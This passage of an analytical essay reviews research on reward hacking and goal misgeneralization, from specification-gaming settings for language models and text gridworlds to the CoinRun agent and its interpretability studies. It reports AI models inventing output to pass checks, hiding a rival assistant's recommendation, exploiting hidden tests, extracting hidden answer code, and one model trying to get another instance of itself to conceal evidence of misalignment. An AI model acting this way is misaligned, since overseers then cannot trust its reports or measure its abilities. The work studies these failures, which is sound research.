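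- In a data-entry setting, the model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. The checking script, which the model can read, accepts any text of 200 to 500 characters. The model games it by inventing a summary and not mentioning the missing article.
- In a sales setting, the model needs $45,000 more to reach its quota on the last day of the quarter. The only valid sale is worth $30,024, and the others break a rule, for instance by giving too large a discount.
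- A customer-service setting measures how much more often the model withholds a rating link from a rude customer than from a friendly one.
- An email setting measures whether the model hides a colleague's recommendation of a better email assistant more often than a recommendation of a better assistant for Slack, a messaging program.
- Two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for an answer that is wrong or an action that is misaligned.

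Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The models date from 2025, so the rates do not describe the newest systems.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming was higher after training in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The training had included coding problems, so the larger rise in coding is consistent with training having reinforced similar exploits. But they could not inspect the training of the frontier models, so they could not tell how much gaming carried over from reinforced exploits and how much came from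 the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Part of the rise may also reflect greater skill, because some of the models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything before the training.

Most of the specific loopholes were new to the models, since the researchers had just built most of the settings, but the type of loophole was not new, at least in coding. Anthropic attributes Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing special cases for tests partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded it. Where training is known to have rewarded the habit, the exploit is as uninformative about goals as the boat's circling.

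The settings without code are better candidates for new exploits, but the models' behavior in them has other possible explanations. A model that hides a recommendation of a rival email assistant may want a high rating, but it may also want to avoid being replaced, which would serve almost any long-term goal. In the sales setting, the standard prompt makes reaching the quota the model's top priority and only advises against discounts over 10%. When a stricter prompt forbade the invalid sales, gaming fell to nearly zero, so perhaps many of the models had read the original rules as flexible. But a reward-seeker might also have complied, if it took the stricter prompt as a sign of what the grader would accept.

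Other instructions had mixed effects. Telling the models to skip a task they could not do brought gaming in data entry below 3% for every model except Grok, which fell to 7%. In the coding settings, the corresponding option of leaving without submitting a program helped less.

The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. If gaming were an ingrained reflex that the models would reject on reflection, more reasoning should reduce it, and if it were deliberate, more reasoning might increase it. All six models compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. Overall, the results slightly favour deliberate gaming, but they don't show whether the models deliberate about reward or about some narrower aim, such as passing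 the tests they are given.

### The boat race with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had control over training, which outside researchers usually lack. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017, into text for language models. In the environments that test for misstated objectives, an observed reward represents what the designers wrote down and a hidden reward represents what they wanted. One of these environments, Boat Race, is a small version of CoastRunners. The agent scores by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction around a track, but it can also score by stepping on and off a single arrow.

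They first tested four large models without any training on the task. Each model saw the grid, its own symbol and the available moves, but no description of the reward. GPT-5-mini kept stepping back and forth on one arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps. Çağatan and Zhao call the first behaviour an exploit. But GPT-5-mini hadn't been told what scored, and it averaged only 9.43 in observed reward, against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, so it seems more likely that it had failed to work out the task. Krakovna had noted in AI Impacts' interview that separating specification gaming from a capability failure in language models takes a judgment call. The missing instructions were certainly part of the trouble. When the researchers told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

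A second environment, Absent Supervisor, raises a similar doubt. The agent receives a penalty for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present. All four models usually took the shortcut, whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken it only when the supervisor was away.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Their method samples several attempts at the same task and strengthens those that scored above the others. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both rewards. Afterwards they stepped back and forth on a single arrow in Boat Race, and the two larger ones earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. We know that the models hit on this exploit early and that training reinforced it, so we can learn no more about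 their goals from it than we could from the original boat.

The miniature is in one respect more instructive than CoastRunners, because its exploit earned no more reward than the intended behaviour. Stepping back and forth earned about 22, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned about 24 on the same reward by driving laps. An agent that planned to maximize its reward would therefore have had no reason to prefer the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the smaller models never tried a full lap during training, so there was nothing better to reinforce. This explanation needs only the selection claim, applied to the behaviour that the models happened to try.

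The researchers tried several changes to see whether the failures would go away:

- Larger models still stepped back and forth in Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor the gap between the two rewards narrowed at 14 billion parameters but remained. For lack of computing budget, the researchers reported the largest model's runs on these two environments before training had fully settled.
- A method that credits individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference in Absent Supervisor.
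- A prompt that encouraged exploration worked at first in Absent Supervisor, until the model found the shortcut.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help there either.
- A small bonus for varied output left the exploits in place, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

None of these changes altered the reward. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut still earned more reward whenever the supervisor was away, so better exploration alone gave the agent no incentive to abandon it. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models. That conclusion is broad for experiments on small models in tiny environments, but the results are evidence against the exploits being specific to one training method.

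### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the outside evaluator METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose cheating made its abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

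The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

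These exploits are much closer to real work than circling in a lagoon, and they took considerable skill. The particular hidden files may well have been new to the model, but METR's post does not report whether OpenAI's training had rewarded similar tricks, so we don't know whether the exploits were new in the relevant sense. Both examples would also fit a model that had learned to produce whatever answer would pass a test, so they provide little evidence for reward-seeking in particular.

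Less cheating would not settle the question either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious misalignment. If future models showed far fewer such tendencies, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

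## What the CoinRun agent did and which explanations fit

The boat in CoastRunners scored well by circling, so researchers could not tell from its behaviour whether it was pursuing the score or had only learned to hit targets. They can tell only in situations where the reward and a proxy for it favour different behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) created such a situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training an agent to collect a coin and then moving the coin. They first released the work in 2021 and hoped it would draw attention to learned goals as CoastRunners had drawn attention to misstated objectives.

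### Training with the coin at the end

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, and there is no other way to earn points. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

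The agent saw only the pixels of the current image. Its network had no memory of earlier images and did not receive the reward as an input. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. After each batch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic estimated, and it limits how far one update can change the actor. PPO is a model-free policy gradient method, the kind Turner had in mind when he argued that reward probably won't become a trained agent's goal.

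The number of levels matters because an agent trained on only a few could memorize a sequence of moves and then fail in any new level, which would be a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as one of two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The other is a proxy for the intended objective. In CoinRun, the proxy was the right-hand end of the level.

For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent had not seen such levels in training, and the researchers did not update its network during the test. It avoided obstacles as well as before, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points did the same, as did a CoinRun agent that another group had trained and published.

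Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to move right. Other descriptions, such as heading for the tall wall at the end, fit the same runs. But a further test with a wall the agent could pass through favoured moving right.

### How many coins an agent collects by accident

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin because the coin is in its path. To find out how often this would happen to an agent that ignores the coin, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent touched a coin it could not see. The trained agent touched the coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

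In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Without that baseline, the agent might seem to have been trying to get the coin and often failing.

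With so many levels, chance would typically shift the agent's result by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference of 3.63 points is real. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava, and at not getting stuck. This is plausible because an agent that survives longer passes more coins. It explains the small difference in Langosco and colleagues' experiment less naturally, because the comparison there was with an agent that treats the coin as invisible, not with a clumsier program. The agent may have learned mainly to go right and also, weakly, to approach coins.

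The agent's behaviour in individual levels is more informative than the totals. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues' agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was in view behind the agent. An agent whose goal was the coin would have turned back. Another agent they trained did go back for the coin in the same situation, so turning back was possible.

### Comparing a coin-seeker with a coin-blind agent

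Suppose that an agent collects the coin in 59 of 100 levels, about the rate Armstrong and colleagues found. Assume that a coin-seeker would collect it 95% of the time. A coin-blind agent, which runs right whether or not there is a coin, would collect it 55.5% of the time, like the simple program. Assume also that, under either hypothesis, the result in one level does not change the chances in the next.

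Each coin the agent collects favours the coin-seeker by a ratio of 0.95 / 0.555, or about 1.7. Each coin it misses favours the coin-blind agent by 0.445 / 0.05, or 8.9. Over the 100 levels, the likelihood ratio in favour of the coin-blind agent is

(0.555 / 0.95)^59 × (0.445 / 0.05)^41 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25.

The ratio is enormous because a coin-seeker that succeeds 95% of the time would hardly ever miss 41 coins out of 100. But the 95% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A displaced coin might be hard to reach even for a coin-seeker.

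Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents using ACE, their proprietary method to look for goals that fit the training data. ACE compared images from 50 test levels, without reward information, with training images that had or had not earned reward. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent trained to maximize the average of the two collected 65.42% of the coins. After a person identified the coin as the right goal, an agent trained on that candidate collected 71.70%.

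If we replace the assumed 95% with 71.7%, the ratio falls from 10^25 to about 31. That is still strong evidence by Royall's rough guide, but a few more collected coins would noticeably change it. The right ratio is probably somewhere in between, because the agent that collected 71.70% had only 100,000 further training steps to learn to go for the coin.

| Explanation | Assumed success rate | Ratio in favour of the coin-blind agent, given 59 coins in 100 levels |
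|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin and is very good at getting it | 95% (invented) | About 10^25 |
| Wants the coin and is as good at getting it as Armstrong and colleagues' retrained agent | 71.7% | About 31 |
| Aims for both the coin and the right-hand end | 65.4% | About 1.9 |
| Wants reward and firmly believes that it lies to the right | 55.5% | 1 |

It is reasonable to assume the misses are independent if a program generates the levels separately and the agent has no memory. But the assumption would fail if a coin-seeker had a single defect that affected every level. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position might not recognize it elsewhere. All 41 misses would then have the same cause and would provide little more evidence than one miss.

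This resembles the case of the agent that wants doors but cannot recognize a blue one, but that explanation is weaker here because the coin looked the same as before. The network might still have learned the coin and the wall as a single pattern, but then its goal was not coins in general, as the designers wanted. Agents that encountered even a few displaced coins in training were much more likely to go for the coin, so the problem was not a general inability to see displaced coins.

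### An agent that wants reward and believes it lies to the right

The last row of the table describes a misinformed reward-seeker. Reward came at the right-hand end in all 100,000 training levels, so an agent that wanted reward might well believe that it always would. That agent would run right and pass the coin, just like an agent that had only learned to go right, so we cannot tell the two apart from this behavior.

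Both explanations give every run the same probability, so their likelihood ratio is 1 after 100 levels and would still be 1 after 50,000. The CoinRun result therefore cannot rule out that the agent wanted reward.

But the belief has to be firm. A less certain reward-seeker would notice that its experience fits a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end equally well, because the two had always gone together. Picking up the coin would usually take only a short detour, so it should try for both. Armstrong and colleagues' agent that maximized the average of the two candidate rewards did roughly this. As the table shows, 59 coins in 100 levels would barely distinguish such an agent from a coin-blind one. The behavior of the agent that kept jumping at the wall is much better evidence, because an agent trying for both would have gone back for the coin.

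The remaining explanation is that the agent sought reward and did not change its belief about where reward was, even when it stood at the wall and the level carried on, which had never happened in training. The agent could not remember how long it had been there, so perhaps it could not learn from the missing reward. But these assumptions are added to make the hypothesis fit, and there are independent reasons to doubt it. The network never received the reward as an input, and it could score well in training by learning to go right. Representing reward separately, and forming a belief about where it was, would not have raised the score.

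"It learned to go right" is therefore the much more plausible explanation of this agent's behaviour, even though the test does not favour it. The reasons come from how Langosco and colleagues built and trained the network. Those reasons do not apply to a language model, which has read about rewards and graders and can receive new information about them in its instructions.

### Was the experiment fair?

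Training never distinguished the coin from the right-hand end, so the agent had no chance to learn the right goal, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the relation between situations and reward in their environment as underspecified, and call goal misgeneralization unavoidable when the biases of the training algorithm do not match the behaviour the designers want. They compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Two reward functions can make the same behaviour best in every situation the observer has seen but make different behaviour best elsewhere.

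*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the CoinRun goal correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. This is true of the code, but code that rewarded reaching the right-hand end instead would have produced the same scores throughout training, and so the same agent. So it would be wrong to say that the agent was shown the correct goal and preferred another.

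But the objection does not help the coded-objective hypothesis. An agent with a coded objective would go to the coin in the test however little the training levels had revealed, so the missing information can explain the failure only if the agent has to learn what earns reward.

The critic could add that nobody told the agent that the reward had moved. This seriously limits what the experiment can show about reward-seekers, and Langosco and colleagues could not have fixed it just by adding a message, because their network could not receive or understand one. Even collecting a coin would not have taught the agent anything, because the level would have ended and the network would not have changed.

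A more capable system might recognize for itself, on seeing a coin in the middle of a level, that its training fitted two goals. It could then try both or ask a person which was meant. A system capable of scientific work could presumably do this, but it would have a reason to only if it wanted reward or wanted whatever its designers had intended. A system that wanted to reach the right-hand end would have no reason to ask, and neither would Bostrom's AI with the goal of making people smile.

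The experimenters chose CoinRun, but they did not have to build in a perfect proxy, because its levels already had the coin at the far right. This partly answers another complaint, that they picked a game with such a proxy. CoinRun is part of Procgen, a benchmark designed to study and encourage generalization. The varied obstacles made the agent's skills carry over to new levels, but the coin's fixed position left its goal ambiguous.

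The choice of game does not bias the comparison between a coin-seeker and an agent that goes right, because a coin-seeker should go to the coin whichever game the researchers choose. But because of that choice, we cannot use the result to estimate how often trained agents learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be common in complex environments, where they may be easier to learn than the intended objective or provide more frequent feedback. This is sensible, but we cannot learn how often it holds from an experiment in which the proxy matched the reward perfectly.

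### What the result counts against

The result is strong evidence that the CoinRun agent was neither a coded-objective agent nor a reward-seeker that knew where the reward was, because either would have gone to the coin. It is also evidence that the agent had not learned the intended goal. Anyone who claims that an agent trained on a reward function will pursue that function in new situations has to explain why this one did not.

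The CoinRun result does not count against the selection claim. The agent reached the coin in training, so PPO favoured behaviour that scored well. The agent faced a moved coin only after that selection had ended. Langosco and colleagues use scores to separate goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, because an agent that has misgeneralized scores poorly on its reward function. In the test levels, the agent earned nothing on runs where it missed the coin.

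How much the CoinRun result weakens the misspecified-objective version depends on how its defenders expect a system to get its goal. If they expect ordinary training to give the system the stated objective, CoinRun is a clear counterexample. If they expect designers to build a planner around a coded objective, the result has little bearing, because Langosco and colleagues did not build one. Defenders could also have in mind a reward-seeker that understands its situation, but the CoinRun agent was too simple to test that possibility.

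The learned-goal version does better, although it had not predicted this particular goal. As with the red objects in the maze, it has to spread its prediction over several goals that fit the training. Suppose it gave "go right" only a 1% chance of being the goal the agent learned. If a coin-seeker succeeds 95% of the time, which is a favourable assumption, the learned-goal version's ratio against a coded-objective agent would still be about 10^23. If a coin-seeker succeeds 71.7% of the time, the advantage from 100 levels would disappear, because 1% of a ratio of 31 is about 0.3. The case would then rest on longer tests and on behaviour such as the jumping at the wall. At either success rate, the learned-goal version gains only if going right was a goal in some meaningful sense, and a fixed habit of moving right could produce many of the same runs.

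### The claim of vindication

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, presented these experiments as a vindication of earlier warnings about learned goals, under the title "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". His claim has some merit. Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019 that a trained system could keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong goal, and the CoinRun agent behaved as they had described.

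People who rejected the risk argument could have made a similar prediction. Machine-learning researchers already knew that image classifiers often rely on features that work only in the training data, and Langosco and colleagues point out the resemblance. The CoinRun result was therefore about as probable on the view that networks take shortcuts as on the view that they acquire goals that could one day be dangerous. Langosco and colleagues are also more careful about the mechanism than the video's title is, and state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, the learned internal search that was Hubinger and colleagues' main worry.

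In a 2023 online discussion of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, one commenter disagreed with the title for a different reason, calling the video's examples mostly outer alignment failures, meaning failures of the stated objective. The commenter's clearest case was a related experiment in which an agent learned to go to the corner of a maze where the cheese had always been. The commenter blamed the reward because, in training, it had not been enough to distinguish the right behaviour from the wrong one.

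The commenter conceded that CoinRun was stronger evidence of an inner failure, saying that researchers had looked inside the agent and found that it valued the coin and disliked obstacles. This is a weak basis for treating the two experiments differently. When Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without a visible coin, the coin made no discernible difference to their critic's estimates. The two experiments also have the same structure, with a reward attached to an object that never moved in training. If the ambiguity makes the maze a failure of the stated objective, it should make CoinRun one too.

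CoinRun has become a standard illustration, whatever one calls the agent's behavior. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent with the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization, in a box on how misalignment can arise. The box's example of goal misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

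Bengio and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization by saying that a model may draw "incorrect general lessons from its training data". This wording suits the evidence because it fits both an agent that learned to go right and one that wanted reward but was wrong about where to find it. Their summary that the agent "ignored the coin" is a little too strong, since the coin may have had a small influence on its behavior. They use the example only to illustrate one way a model can become misaligned, and a single clear case is enough for that.

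## Whether the CoinRun agent pursues a goal

Langosco and colleagues watched where the CoinRun agent ran and concluded that it had learned to move right. The learned-goal version claims more than this. It predicts that training produces agents with goals, and a system could run right without having any. Whether the CoinRun agent had a goal depends partly on what we require of one. Researchers use at least three standards:

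- The system's behaviour looks like the competent pursuit of a goal.
- A goal predicts the behaviour better than a fixed rule from observations to actions.
- The system searches internally for ways to meet an objective.

The CoinRun agent looks like it is pursuing a goal. But Langosco and colleagues compared goals and fixed rules as explanations of behaviour only on much simpler paths, and there is no evidence that the agent searches internally.

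### Behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal

The most permissive standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. We take this stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Roughly, the view is that no fact independent of an observer settles whether a system really has goals, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains, so we can only ask how well that description predicts what the system does.

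Shah and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization on this idea. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. For their examples, they also required that the task be non-trivial and that the model score close to the best possible, which rules out saying, for example, that a stone has the goal of staying where it is.

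The CoinRun agent meets this standard, because it reliably gets past enemies and lava to the right-hand end of levels it has never seen, which is not trivial. But many simple systems would meet it too, so meeting it doesn't show whether the agent has a goal in any sense that should worry us.

### Comparing a goal with a fixed rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a stricter standard. Describing a system as a device means specifying directly how it responds to its inputs, while describing it as an agent means specifying what it is trying to optimize. Any system can be described either way, so the standard compares how probable each description makes the system's behaviour.

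A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is closer to being an agent. It can choose strong moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Yet a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A purely reactive network can therefore count as an agent by this standard.

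Langosco and colleagues adopted the method for their formal definition. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system did in a sequence of situations. Let R be a reward function that an agent might be optimizing and d a device. Each R and each d has a prior weight η. Then

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d).

The agent explanation has to average over many possible goals, just as the learned-goal version does. On Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the test is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. If we consider agents and devices equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

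P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

To calculate p_agt(τ | R), Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε. If an agent takes 20 steps and each is the only best action, the probability of its path is 1/21, or about 0.05. If it had chosen at random among four directions, the probability would be about 10⁻¹². The devices in their experiment choose each move based on the previous move and the kind of cell in front of them.

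Orseau and colleagues tried the method on paths through a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A direct path to the magenta balloon favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. A path that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still favoured the agent explanation. Running in circles for 25 steps strongly favoured the device explanation.

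The same result held for a system that followed the walls, by a ratio of more than ten million. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts this system's path better than saying that it wants to avoid walls. This case is uncomfortably close to CoinRun, because "run right, and jump when something is in the way" is also a short rule.

The result depends on which goals we allow. One of Orseau and colleagues' paths headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation fit this path better than the agent explanation if an agent had to keep a single goal throughout, but the agent explanation fit far better once they allowed an agent to switch goals.

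The number of possible goals matters too. Suppose a system moves right for 20 steps along an open row. With Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the device explanation gives this path a probability of

6 / (21 × 22 × 23) ≈ 0.00056.

Suppose there are N equally weighted goals, one of which makes every step on the path the only best action, while the others contribute almost nothing. The path then has a probability of 1 / (21 × N) under the agent explanation. With 4 possible goals, the path is 21 times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, but with 400 it is nearly 5 times more likely under the device explanation. So we can't settle whether moving right is a goal or a rule until we decide how many other goals we would have taken seriously.

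### The calculation on gridworld paths

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated four types of path with hand-written rules rather than a trained network. One type imitated an agent that goes to where the goal used to be. The table gives their results as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable path. The last two columns compare the probability calculated from these rounded figures, using natural logarithms, with the probability they published.

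| Type of path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | P(agent), recalculated | P(agent), as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | Over 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | Over 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the path crosses a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.05 | 0.0674 |
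| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Over 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old position, the likelihood ratio in favour of an agent is

e^(30 − 14.1) = e^15.9 ≈ 8 million.

This already accounts for not knowing the goal in advance. The researchers gave equal weight to the intended goal and each accessible square, at most 401 possibilities in all, so this uncertainty could add no more than ln 401, or about 6, to the agent's figure.

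For the capability failure, the probability of an agent is

1 / (1 + e^(72 − 69)) ≈ 0.05.

Rounding can explain the printed figure of 0.0674. The unrounded difference could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and a difference of about 2.6 gives that figure.

The calculation shows that the definition can distinguish an agent that goes competently to the wrong place from one that gets lost, but the researchers never applied it to CoinRun, so it doesn't show that the CoinRun agent had a goal. They had constructed the misgeneralizing path as the shortest route to a particular square, so unsurprisingly a goal explained it well. They also acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

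Another reason not to apply the result to CoinRun is that the agent explanations could use the system's position on the grid, while the devices could use only the type of cell in front of them. The CoinRun network receives the whole image, so a fair comparison would have to let the fixed rules use it too. A rule for running right and dealing with obstacles might then do well.

### The critic and the permeable wall

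Evidence from inside the CoinRun network bears on whether the agent searched for ways to meet an objective. Using 950 images of different stages of the levels, Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates of future reward. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Maps of which pixels influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they didn't settle whether the coin had some influence.

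The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stayed to the left of it or gone back after passing through.

The actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, even though they shared most of the layers that processed the image. This makes it harder to attribute a single goal to the network. It also counts against the most obvious way the agent could have searched for good outcomes, which is to score its options with the critic, because the actor's choices conflicted with the critic's scores. The actor could still contain another way of scoring options that nobody has found. Any search would have to happen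 in a single pass from image to action, since the network had no memory.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a mechanistic description of planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Langosco and colleagues offer no comparable evidence of planning in the CoinRun agent. They state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. They add that the two might be equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, but such a definition would only extend the term to behaviour they had already observed.

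### Does the network represent the coin?

The agent was probably aiming at something other than the coin if its network detected the moved coin and ignored it, but the failure may have been partly perceptual if the network did not detect the coin.

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an agent on the original version of CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version. They calculated how activity in a hidden layer raised or lowered the critic's estimate, and grouped these effects into features. One feature responded to coins and usually raised the estimate. Others responded to hazards such as buzzsaws.

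They edited out some of the hazard features and confirmed that the network used them. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels in which a buzzsaw stopped the agent rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. They also edited out the feature for enemies moving left, but not the one for coins.

A feature that detects coins and raises the critic's estimate does not establish that the agent wanted coins, because the coin may have mattered only as a sign that the end of the level was near. Hilton and colleagues point out that a coin and a long wall both appeared at the end of every level. If the sight of the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same effect. The same published agent later ran past coins that had been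 moved, so a network can detect coins without the agent pursuing them.

The agent that kept jumping at the wall may have failed to respond to the coin behind it because its training had never shown it a coin it had already passed. In Hilton and colleagues' training images, the agent was always in the centre and the coin never appeared in the left half, which may also have been true for the agent at the wall. Whether or not this explains its behaviour, the agent had not learned to pursue coins wherever they were.

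The same tools gave less clear results once the coin was moved, because no single feature then seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. Jacob Hilton suggested first identifying the coin feature on ordinary levels, then measuring its effect on levels where the coin had been moved. If the effect was smaller there, researchers could check whether the feature responded less to the coin or whether later layers used the feature less. This would help distinguish a failure to perceive the coin from a difference in what the agent was aiming at.

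Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used a different method to look for signs that the coin affects the agent. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. When the first agent was uncertain about its next move in a test level, the expert chose the move. The expert took over most often at the far wall, and rarely when the first agent encountered the coin.

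Trinh and colleagues mention the interpretation that the agent had realized there was no coin to find. A simpler interpretation is that levels had always ended at the wall in training, so the network had not learned what to do after reaching it.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The helper that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other helper received only the first agent's internal representation of the image. It called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges. The researchers concluded that the first agent's internal representation did not capture the coin.

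This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Coins were often on ledges, so asking for help near ledges worked very well, and the second helper may not have needed information about coins even if it was available. A more direct test would be to see whether a small program, called a probe, can be trained to read the coin's location from the network's activity.

The two studies may also be compatible. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in the third of five image-processing layers and measured its effect on the critic, while Trinh and colleagues used a representation close to the actor's output. A network could detect coins at an early stage and discard most or all of that information before choosing an action. If a little remained, that would fit the slight attraction to the coin that Langosco and colleagues measured.

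### Why behaviour is not enough

The same difficulty in inferring a system's goal from its behaviour arises outside CoinRun. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why behaviour alone may not reveal a system's goal. A system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. A system with a bad goal may also behave well for strategic reasons, as in deceptive alignment.

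They therefore examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through a grid toward a goal square. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activity. The map had about 70% of the cells right and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions.

Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's mistakes with the map they had decoded from it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map, though an observer who saw only these moves might have concluded that it wasn't pursuing the goal. Some of the moves would have matched by chance, however, since there were only four directions.

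After the model had reasoned, the best probe also predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the researchers could not show that the model used the decoded information. In preliminary tests, altering activity in a single layer at the probed positions did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at particular positions in the text.

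In another test, the grid contained a useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A system can therefore pursue a goal and still have habits that lead it away from that goal.

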